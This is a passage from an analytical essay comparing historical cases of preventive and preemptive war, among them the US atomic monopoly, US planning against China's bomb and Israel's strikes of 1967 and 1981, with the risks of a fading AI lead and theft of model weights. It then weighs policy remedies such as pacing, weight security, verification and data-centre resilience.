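Writers who expect a fading AI lead to cause war and writers who expect restraint both cite history. The closest parallel is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 1945 to 1949 and ended partly because of Soviet spying. The United States knew the monopoly was temporary and did not attack the Soviet Union. It is harder to say whether other states have usually shown the same restraint, because historians classify the same wars differently.

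### What the spies took, and what it was worth

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Montreal Review's *Nuclear Counterintuition* recounts that Stalin already had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, before President Truman told him about a new weapon at Potsdam that month. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. In June 1945 Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately described the same method, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. The American government also disclosed a good deal in its official 1945 description of the project, which Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, counts among the reasons for rapid Soviet progress.

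Espionage did not supply the plutonium. Making it takes a reactor loaded with many tonnes of uranium, which the Soviet Union was short of in 1945, and the first Soviet production reactor did not start until 1948. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that espionage saved the Soviet project one to two years. In 1951, a US congressional committee had estimated at least 18 months. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but the officials in charge wanted a copy of the American bomb first because they knew it would work.

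Fuchs's papers were therefore more like stolen AI research than stolen weights. They saved the Soviet Union time, but it still had to build an entire industry to make a bomb, whereas a thief with enough chips can run stolen weights immediately.

Most American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb were too late. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it might take 20 years, partly because he believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. Many of the scientists said about five. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It gave the same dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August. An American weather plane had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and Truman announced the news on 23 September.

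The forecasters knew that the Soviet Union was spying. A Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Canada in 1945 had exposed several agents, including a British atomic physicist. But Washington did not learn what Fuchs had done until he confessed in January 1950. During the monopoly, American officials expected to lose their advantage but did not foresee that theft would speed up the loss. Their behaviour is good evidence of how a leader acts when it expects a rival to catch up, but much weaker evidence of how it acts when it expects a rival to steal its technology.

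Even if Truman had known the full extent of the Soviet theft of atomic secrets, he would have had little extra reason for war. The spies ended the American monopoly only a year or two before it would have ended anyway. In Fearon's model, a theft like this gives the leading state far less reason to fight than one that ends an otherwise permanent lead.

### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

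An American attack on the Soviet Union would probably not have won the war. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. American war plans centred on an air offensive with these bombs, but Holloway notes that a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have occupied much of Western Europe. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs, but by then the Soviet Union had the bomb too.

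The United States also tried to bargain. In 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body should control atomic energy. According to Weapons and Warfare, Moscow saw the plan as a way to obstruct the Soviet programme while letting the Americans back out of disarming at a late stage. The United States faced a commitment problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop first and trust it to disarm afterwards. An AI leader would face the same problem if it promised to share benefits with a laggard that stopped competing.

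Some people argued for using the US atomic monopoly while it lasted. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study the Pentagon released, finds this reasoning in remarks by Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war, while *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he proposed only a conditional threat, meant to prevent a war. The two positions are closer than they look, because a government that makes such a threat must carry it out or back down if the other side refuses.

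The idea was also widespread among American defence planners after 1945, according to the military historian Gentile, although leaders were often cryptic about it because it offended an American ideal of never striking first. But in August 1950, with American troops fighting in Korea, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace. The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards the air force suspended the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if he got the order.

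*Historical Trends on Preemption* says preventive war was never seriously considered, probably mainly because of moral aversion. *NSC 68*, a secret government strategy paper of April 1950, gave military doubts as well as moral objections. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that drafted it between February and April, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

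Nitze's team described a textbook preventive motive. American military capability was growing but "declining relative to the USSR". The team estimated that, under existing programmes, the Soviet Union might have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack by about 1954. It then considered whether to carry on as before, withdraw to the Western Hemisphere, go to war soon, or rearm much faster.

NSC 68 rejected preventive war partly because atomic attacks alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. Even after a victory, the United States would have to try to build a peaceful order among people who doubted that the war had been just. NSC 68 kept the distinction between prevention and preemption that later governments often blurred. It ruled out attacking except in response to "a blow which is on its way or about to be delivered".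 In that case, it called for American forces to strike first if possible, and it described the advantage of doing so as growing.

Rearmament was the remaining course. Nitze's team hoped that American superiority in atomic weapons, while it lasted, would restrain the Soviet Union long enough for the United States and its allies to build up their other forces. Each year of rearmament would further postpone the dangerous date. The team also warned that the build-up itself risked war, and that this risk would grow the longer the government delayed the build-up.

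### The fear of decline as a "wasting asset"

The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks that the shrinking lead influenced American policy far more than the rejection of preventive war suggests. His essay *A "Wasting Asset"*, which covers 1949 to 1954, argues that American officials were cautious while their forces were weak, became more willing to take risks once rearmament had strengthened those forces, and worried throughout about when the Soviet Union would cancel their advantage. In a 1953 memorandum on the cost of deterrence, for example, President Eisenhower asked whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment.

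*Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg, 1999) describes *NSC 68* as an aggressive document. It called for an advantage so overwhelming that the Soviet Union would have to retreat without a shot being fired, and Nitze later wrote of "taking increased risks of general war" to get a satisfactory settlement. But Trachtenberg explains that the government never carried out this policy. Rearmament took two years to change the balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower cut military spending, and by the end of 1954 the United States had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

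Fear of decline therefore affected budgets, plans and how much risk officials were willing to consider, but did not lead any president to choose war. A state leading in AI could likewise press harder in a dispute over Taiwan, for instance, because it expected its position to be worse in a year, even if it never decided to attack a laggard.

In this period, the United States reacted to the discovery of one theft by speeding up its own weapons programme. Truman had already decided, at the end of January 1950, to continue work on the hydrogen bomb when Fuchs was arrested for spying. Fuchs had attended a meeting on the bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, so American officials had to assume that Moscow knew what he knew. The Joint Chiefs asked for an all-out effort, and Truman approved a faster programme in March. This response overestimated what Moscow had gained, because the design Fuchs had seen did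 not work, and American scientists found the one that did only in 1951. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 had already pushed Washington to hurry, so nobody can say how much of the acceleration was due to Fuchs.

### Israel in 1967 and 1981

Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the standard example of a preemptive war. In May, Egypt moved large forces into the Sinai desert, told United Nations peacekeepers to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June, Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields and destroyed about 300 planes, most of them on the ground. Either air force could cripple the other by striking first, so being attacked without having struck was much worse than fighting a war that both sides had started. In the first-strike model, the difference between these two outcomes creates the pressure to preempt.

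Israel's 1967 attack was only partly a response to first-strike pressure. American intelligence did not expect Egypt to attack, and Menachem Begin, a minister in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployment had not proved that an attack was coming. Israel also faced a deadline regardless of Egypt's plans, because it had called up its reservists and its economy could not manage without them for long. If it sent them home while Egypt's army stayed in the Sinai, it would be weaker than before, which is closer to a preventive motive. Despite both pressures, the cabinet waited about three weeks while the United States looked for a diplomatic solution.

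Israel's attack on Osirak was plainly preventive. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed this French-built reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack Israel, but Prime Minister Begin feared what it might do years later. Israel struck that month because it wanted to act before Iraq loaded the fuel, since bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. A leader considering an attack on a data centre would have a similar reason to act early, because more hospitals and businesses would be using it once it was running.

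How much Israel gained is uncertain. Iraq lost the reactor but kept its scientists. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack turned a hesitant programme into a secret and much more determined one. The Gulf War of 1991 interrupted that programme before it produced a weapon. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid gave Israel more time but made Iraq harder to monitor.

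### The attack on China that never came

President Kennedy thought that a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. In July 1963 he instructed his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons, because the countries without them shouted loudest. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show the extent of the American planning.

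The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb China's nuclear facilities with conventional weapons. The plan they finished in December 1963 needed a great many flights, and the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack as well. General Chiang Ching-kuo of Taiwan suggested sending commandos. Kennedy asked him whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men so far inland without losing the planes.

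The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, who first asked how much a Chinese bomb would change. The State Department's October 1963 study accepted that it would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. But American weapons could reach China, while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. Johnson therefore thought China was very unlikely to use a bomb first unless the mainland was under serious attack, and he saw no change in the real balance of power.

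Johnson then led a study of possible attacks on the Chinese facilities, which he completed in April 1964. He thought American intelligence might not have found all the targets. A successful attack would set China back perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. Johnson also saw benefits, since India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. He still concluded that the threat did not justify great political damage or military risks.

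In the terms of Fearon's model, Robert Johnson had found that China's bomb would shift power only slightly and that a strike would only postpone the shift. President Lyndon Johnson had further reasons for restraint, since he faced an election and wanted to avoid a war with China. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

How close the United States came to attacking is disputed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to both presidents, later called the White House discussions talk without serious planning or real intent, but the records show more than that. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. Burr and Richelson read the note more cautiously and say Bundy may have been endorsing further study. They have no doubt that an attack would have done far more harm than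 good.

An attack on China's nuclear program might also have missed the plant that made the bomb's fuel. American analysts assumed that China was making plutonium. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed them a test site that could be ready in two months, but they predicted no test before the end of the year because they thought China couldn't yet have enough plutonium. China used enriched uranium instead, from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts believed was behind schedule. Johnson's study had suggested that a sabotage team might be able to destroy the installation at Baotou, where the analysts placed a plutonium reactor, but that raid would have left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

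Officials could also overestimate how quickly a rival would catch up. In the spring of 1965 naval intelligence predicted that China would have a basic submarine-launched missile within a few years. Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, joined other navy officials in proposing to sink a Chinese missile submarine on its first voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

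The Soviet Union later came to fear China too. During border fighting in August 1969, it threatened action against Chinese nuclear forces but didn't attack. Burr and Richelson doubt that historians yet know whether it intended to.

| Case | Main mechanism | Rival's nuclear weapons at the time | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | Preventive motive | None until August 1949 | Planned for war, did not attack |
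| United States after Fuchs's confession, 1950 | Preventive motive, with a known theft | A few | Sped up its own hydrogen bomb |
| United States and China's bomb, 1960–64 | Preventive motive | None until October 1964 | Planned strikes, did not attack |
| Israel and Egypt, 1967 | Preemptive pressure, with a preventive element | None | Attacked |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Preventive motive | Some | Threatened, did not attack |
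| Israel and Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Preventive motive | None | Attacked |

### How often states attack before a window closes

Dan Reiter, a political scientist, searched all 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 for preemptive ones, meaning wars in which the attacker struck mainly because it believed it was about to be attacked. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) identifies three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. Reiter argues that such wars are rare because a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies. The Israeli cabinet's three weeks of waiting before attacking in 1967 fit this explanation well.

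Preventive wars seem to be more common than preemptive ones. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* covers 79 major wars between states since Napoleon's time and counts both kinds together. Its best estimate is that 29% of them, or about 23 wars, were one or the other. If Reiter is right that preemption is very rare, most of those must have been preventive. The share ranges from 19% to 33% depending on the rules for classifying a war. It also rose from 15% to 18% between 1815 and 1900 to 30% to 39% after 1945. Nuclear weapons have evidently not ended preventive thinking, at least against states that don't have them.

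In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow argued that states mostly do not exploit temporary military advantages. Germany had a far better chance of beating France in 1905, when Russia was losing a war against Japan and facing revolution at home, than in 1914, but it did not attack. The United States did not use its nuclear superiority against the Soviet Union either. Lebow concluded that leaders often ignore a military advantage if they have no political reason to fight. Case studies like his can show what leaders discussed, which a count of wars can't, but they can't show how often the pattern holds.

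Stephen Van Evera and Dale Copeland give windows much more weight. In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera argues that a closing window is dangerous even when nobody plans to attack, because a declining state hurries its diplomacy and takes bigger risks to settle a dispute before it weakens. Japan in 1941 is a strong case for this view. An American oil embargo was draining its reserves and a huge American shipbuilding programme was under way, so its leaders chose to fight before the odds got worse. Van Evera also thinks false beliefs about power have caused more trouble than real shifts in power.

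Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) claims that major wars are usually started by a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. His main example is Germany, whose leaders feared Russia's growth before both world wars. He thinks fears of decline also led the superpowers into Cold War crises that neither intended to turn into war. Levy places the theory among several centered on preventive logic and notes that historians find such logic behind many decisions to fight.

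The disagreement is partly about how to classify the First World War. Reiter counts it as one of his three preemptive cases, while Copeland treats it as the clearest preventive one. German generals feared that Russia's rearmament would be complete by about 1917, which supports Copeland. In the last days of July 1914 they also feared that Russia would finish mobilising before them, which supports Reiter. Germany had passed up a better window in 1905, which fits Lebow's argument. Leaders may remember a shift in power when they are already in a crisis, rather than start a crisis because of it.

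### Attacks on nuclear programmes

An AI project resembles a nuclear programme more than a rising great power, because a few buildings hold much of what a rival fears. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to do either when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Other researchers later reproduced the main result for past violent conflict, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They used the original data, so they checked the calculation but not how the cases were classified.

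In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. Some of these, such as the Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. The data set ends before Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025. Fuhrmann describes attacks as relatively rare, and serious consideration of them as more frequent.

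The China case fits the finding about retaliation, even though Robert Johnson's study dwelt on how China and world opinion might react to an attack. Johnson had already decided that the threat was small, while Kennedy and Bundy, who thought it was grave, kept looking for ways to attack despite the same risks. Fuhrmann and Kreps would predict this pattern, which suggests that the size of the danger a government sees in a rival's AI could matter more than the penalties for attacking it.

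### Why the counts cannot settle the question

Reiter's figure of three wars in 67 is the share of wars that were preemptive. A government in a crisis instead needs to know how often crises with strong first-strike fears ended in war. Three wars would make the danger about 3% if there were 90 such crises in the period, but a third if there were nine. There is no agreed list of the crises that passed peacefully, and leaders who felt the pressure and resisted it may have left no record. Lee avoids this problem by starting from great-power shifts and then checking which led to war, but the study has only twelve cases.

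A list of today's nuclear powers is biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out any state that lost its programme for good. None of the states on it lost its programme to a preventive attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps reduce this bias by including attacks that governments considered and abandoned, but they still depend on open archives, and American archives are much more open than Soviet or Chinese ones.

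In the three cases most like a contest between the United States and China, a great power with nuclear weapons faced a rival great power that was getting them or building up its first arsenal: the United States with the Soviet Union, the United States with China, and the Soviet Union with China. None led to an attack. If each had carried a one-in-three chance of attack, there would still have been about a 30% chance that all three passed peacefully. The record is encouraging, but three cases are too few to rule out a risk of attack that most people would find intolerable.

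Nuclear deterrence makes it hard to apply lessons from the older wars today. Japan in 1941 and Germany in 1914 could imagine winning without having their capitals destroyed within hours. The American nuclear monopoly is a more reassuring case, because the United States held back even though the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state leading in AI that considered attacking China or the United States today would face far worse retaliation than the United States did under Truman.

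### How far the parallel with AI holds

But Truman's choice was between peace and a world war, and a state leading in AI would have smaller options, such as corrupting a training run or cutting the power to one data centre. The historical record is weakest on this kind of action because states try to hide it. Kennedy was attracted to an attack on China by an "anonymous airplane", and Johnson's study concluded that covert action was the most politically feasible kind as long as the United States could distance itself from it. The rarity of open preventive war between great powers is weak evidence of how often they would sabotage each other if they thought they could get away with it.

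The United States kept much of its advantage after it lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949. It had hundreds of bombs when the Soviet Union had a handful, and in 1950 Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way flights. An AI leader with several times the thief's compute would be in a similar position after its model weights were stolen. However, Soviet factories had years to close the gap, and a stolen model can help design its successor, which a bomb cannot do.

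The end of the atomic monopoly was also easy to detect. Aircraft collected dust from the Soviet explosion, and the test was public knowledge within a month. Stolen weights running in a government data centre would leave no such physical evidence. The leader might still believe it had a monopoly after losing it or, like the analysts of 1964 and 1965, overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress.

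The largest difference between these cases and an AI lead may be the time available to decide. Nitze's team finished its paper about seven months after the Soviet test and thought the real danger was four years away. Robert Johnson's first study of a nuclear China was more than 200 pages long, and several departments discussed it before anyone settled on a policy. Burr and Richelson point out that Kennedy had called the threat intolerable before anyone had done this work. A government that expected to lose its AI lead within weeks would have to decide at that stage, without such a study.

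## Which policies answer which pressure

Nitze's team and Robert Johnson had months to match a policy to a threat. A government that expected to lose its AI lead within weeks would have to rely on plans it had already made. A plan that relieves one pressure can add to another, or leave it unchanged. Burying a data centre does not reassure a rival that fears permanent decline, and a treaty on the pace of research does not repair a software flaw.

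### Three ways to discourage an attack

In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. A state can protect the project so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten a response so that an attack looks too damaging to the attacker, or offer reassurance and rewards so that peace looks better. In the first-strike calculation, protection and threats lower F, the rival's value for striking alone, and reassurance raises P, its value for peace.

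A state pays for protection in advance, whether or not anyone plans to attack, and a single gap can defeat it. An attacker that can't reach a data centre might instead attack the power station or chip factory, or bribe a researcher. Mueller groups strikes on the rival's means of attack with protection, because they also make its attack less likely to succeed. Such strikes between the United States and China could themselves start a war.

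Threats are cheaper for a country that already has a large military, but they work only if the attacker believes them. Threatening to wreck the attacker's own AI project may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly give up its project to destroy the leader's. A much harsher threat is hard to believe as a response to a small attack, and saboteurs who expect to stay hidden needn't fear punishment. Mueller therefore thinks the ability to trace attacks is clearly worth having, whichever approach a state prefers.

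Reassurance takes time because rivals judge a state by its record and trust actions over words. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only while the other side behaves well. But if the leader offers the laggard the use of its best model in return for restraint, the offer loses most of its value once the laggard's spies have copied the model.

### Making a power shift slower and less frightening

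Powell's model showed that the speed of a power shift matters as well as its size, and the earlier example of a worried laggard gives an idea of how much. Without theft, the laggard's 30% chance of winning a war would fall to 5% within a year. In Fearon's model, it would then fight any war that cost it less than two years of the whole prize. If the same fall took three years, it would fight only a war that cost less than half a year of the prize. If the fall took four years or more, it would have no reason to fight even a costless war. (This assumes an even fall each year and a leader that makes full concessions in the meantime, which is generous.)

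A slow shift can still end with a very strong leader, and the laggard has to guess what that leader will do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival ("trampling"). They see two obstacles. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made the country far richer. And a rival that trusts today's president has no assurance about the next one, or about the same president with much more power.

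Costly gestures of goodwill by the United States would often prove nothing about its intentions. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from reaching dominance without being attacked, so it would spend at least as much on such gestures. The same is true of costs that the United States would bear later however it behaved. A penalty for breaking a promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as the gain that an aggressive government would see in domination. Patell and Guest prefer deposits that the United States would get back only by keeping its word, because these don't depend on voters or allies being willing to punish it.

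| Method | How it would reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular talks | Breaking a promise damages the country's reputation | Voters may not mind a broken promise to a rival, and a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules that companies train models to follow | Models would refuse to help subjugate a country | Users can often get round refusals, and anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply |
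| Chips that prevent models from having certain abilities | The leader would lack the tools for domination | The technology may be years away, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| More power for Congress over war and covert action | A president could not easily strike alone | A short strike without troops might fall outside the law |
| Escrow, such as American chips in a country that could seize them | The leader would lose the chips if it attacked | The loss might look small beside the gain, and the leader might take the chips back by force |
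| Weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The leader could not use them to strike first | Either side might fool the sensors, and the leader could keep ordinary weapons as well |
| Automatic locking of key American systems after an American first strike | Aggression would bring its own punishment | A false alarm could be disastrous, and the leader could build new systems without the lock |

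The last three methods are speculative, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. They favour combining several of the milder measures, since none is likely to be enough alone. Some could backfire. For example, new rules on secret weapons programmes that use AI might lead a rival to expect such weapons.

A rival may not need much reassurance, though. In one of Patell and Guest's models, the laggard holds back as long as the chance that the leader will dominate it is no more than the harm of a preventive war divided by the harm of domination. If domination would be five times as bad as the war, the limit is 20%. A laggard that was certain the leader would gain a decisive advantage would have to be at least 80% sure of the leader's restraint, which is hard to achieve between enemies. But if the laggard saw only an even chance that such an advantage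 is possible, and only an even chance that the leader would then obtain it, it would hold back unless it thought the chance of aggression was above 80%. Modest measures could be enough in that case. A laggard that expects to steal the leader's models has one more reason to doubt that it faces domination.

### Agreeing on a pace, and checking it

Limits on AI are hard to verify. Vaynman and Volpe, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and are spread across the whole economy. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the rest of a country's forces, but an inspector examining a leading AI model might learn trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks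 or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI inspect the code on site and report only whether the facility is building a dangerous new model, so that no foreign official would see any secrets. But both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, which brings back the problem of verifying what a model will do.

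Two proposals from November 2026 would set a pace for frontier AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for US legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

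OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested setting the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better.

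Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies might also respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. These objections would matter even more in a treaty, because a foreign government would see only the published number, whereas a company that games the measure at home may face an evaluator on site.

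Both proposals are mainly meant to keep AI safe and under human control, but slower progress at the frontier would also ease a laggard's fear of sudden decline. Amodei's waiting period applies to the stage that worries Hendrycks and Khoja most, when each generation of AI builds the next. This would reassure a laggard only if it believed the American government had no secret project exempt from the limits.

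A one-sided waiting rule is also riskier for the leader if its weights can be stolen. In the earlier example, a thief steals a research model when the leader is two steps of four months each away from superintelligence. If the leader waits three months before each step and the thief doesn't wait, the leader finishes in 14 months instead of eight. With five times the thief's compute, the leader still finishes 26 months ahead. With twice the thief's compute, its margin falls from eight months to two, and with equal compute the thief finishes six months ahead. Amodei's rule would therefore be easier for Washington to accept if American weights were secure or China followed a similar rule.

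*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) goes much further. In its recommended future, called Plan A, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' chips. Spies would have much less to steal, and a laggard would have no growing gap to fear. But the leader would have to agree to give up the advantage it might otherwise fight to keep, so the plan would be hardest to adopt when a government thought its lead was decisive.

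### What the leader can do about its own fear of theft

The policies so far mainly address the laggard's fear. The leader has its own preventive motive if it expects theft to close the gap, and the most direct remedy is to stop the theft. People have doubted whether anyone can keep out a determined state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that companies can build such facilities now with proven technology. They are for inference, which means running a model that has finished training. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts, uses data diodes (devices that let data flow in only one direction) and checks mathematically that critical components work as intended.

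RAND recommends these facilities for national security and emergency work, but they would leave a good deal unprotected. A company trains its models elsewhere first, and its researchers want easy access to them while they work. If a leader secured only the finished copies its government uses, a thief could still try to steal the same models from the laboratory.

The AGI Rideout strategy is meant to work even if security fails. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race between states that each expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They don't offer a way to win or slow that race. They think the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster, however the race goes, and leave later governments as many options as possible. For a leader, one part of the strategy, the ability to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, weakens the preventive motive,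 and the other, a resilient AI industry, eases preemptive pressure.

An American Rideout strategy would reassure a laggard less, since a country that can survive anything its rivals do may seem more dangerous to them. But a laggard could adopt the same strategy, and would then have less to fear from staying behind.

### Keeping enough intact to wait

A government under preemptive pressure needs to know that it could absorb an attack and still respond. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the continuity of compute a national security priority. It reasons that federal agencies and the armed forces are coming to rely on AI, and that a failure in a few data centres could spread to other vital systems. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to disperse data centres and treat them as critical infrastructure, because cybersecurity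 alone won't protect them from missiles.

Dispersal works much better when each site is also hard to destroy. Suppose a country has ten data centres and its armed forces need any two of them to run their most important models. If an attack on each site has a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the attacker has a 74% chance of leaving fewer than two. If hardening cuts the chance for each site to 70%, the attacker's chance of leaving fewer than two falls to 15%.

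Needing less AI helps too. If one surviving data centre would be enough, the two chances fall to 35% and 3%. A country can achieve this by keeping spare capacity and training its forces to fight without their models for a while. Mazarr recommends such practice in "degraded modes" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under his proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the United States would also improve its intelligence on rivals' AI, avoid falling far behind, and build up its resilience.

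Mazarr's case assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that nobody faces a sudden and total defeat. He concedes that a single sharp threshold would change the situation. In that case, his advice on resilience would still reduce preemptive pressure, but the promises he recommends would have to hold despite a strong preventive motive.

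Communication can change a government's estimate of the chance that its rival is about to attack. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A similar line for AI could let a government ask its rival about a strange failure in a training run before concluding that it was sabotage. The rival might lie, but a state that expects investigators to find the truth later has some reason to be honest. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals agree beforehand on how serious each kind of sabotage is, so that neither mistakes an attack on a cooling system for the start of a wider war.

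### Closing windows before someone uses them

An exploitation window closes harmlessly if defenders fix the weakness before anyone uses it. An attacker who hears that a repair is coming has a reason to hurry, so the finder does best to warn the software's maker privately, help with the repair and publish afterwards. That is difficult when the weakness is in a code that millions of organisations use, because they must be told about it before they can switch. Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with this in December by announcing that weaknesses existed but withholding the methods.

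Early access lets defenders search their systems for vulnerabilities before a thief can. But every additional user of a restricted model is another way for it to leak, as Anthropic found when outsiders got into Mythos Preview. Partners could do most of the same work with less risk by using the model in a highly secure data centre instead of receiving the weights. Funding people who repair software may help more than widening access, because repairs lagged far behind discoveries in Project Glasswing.

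Governments also keep software flaws secret for their own spies to use. The United States decides which ones to disclose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. The theft of a model that is good at finding flaws would be a good reason to reopen all those decisions at once, since the thief's copy could soon find the same flaws.

Better weight security also relieves this pressure, by making the capability last. An owner who can wait for higher stakes may never need to use it.

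Fixing software flaws also reassures a rival, and theft doesn't undo that reassurance. A Windows patch protects ministries in Beijing as well as in Washington, so the Chinese government gains nothing by stealing it. An agency that was using the flaw against Beijing would lose its access, which is why governments don't disclose every flaw they find.

### Where the remedies collide

Weight security and pacing work much better together than apart. Security protects the leader's lead and so, as the earlier example showed, may give the laggard a motive to fight. Pacing could remove that motive, since a decline spread over four years gave the laggard no reason for war. Security in turn makes pacing less risky, because a leader that waits with unprotected weights may lose its lead to a thief.

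Hendrycks and colleagues hope to protect weights from terrorists while leaving AI projects open to sabotage by states. Ordinary good security might roughly achieve this, since a criminal gang has far fewer resources than an intelligence service. But weights stolen by a foreign intelligence service can leak again, and a company that knows how to keep everyone out would struggle to explain to its customers why it hadn't.

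Hardening data centres presents a similar conflict. Mazarr wants AI facilities to be able to survive an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them and warn that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. Mueller observes that a state can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

Part of the conflict disappears if the two sides treat data centres differently depending on their use. Armed forces need to run models in a crisis, which takes far fewer chips than training a new one. A state could harden a few sites for running models and leave its largest training centres exposed, so that a rival could still interrupt a rush to build superintelligence. The escrow idea is similar in that the United States would remotely use chips it kept abroad, while another country could still seize them. Running and training models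 would be harder to separate once AI does most AI research, because running models would then be a large part of building new ones. The exposed training centres would also remain tempting targets in a crisis, though losing them would do less harm to the state's ability to fight.

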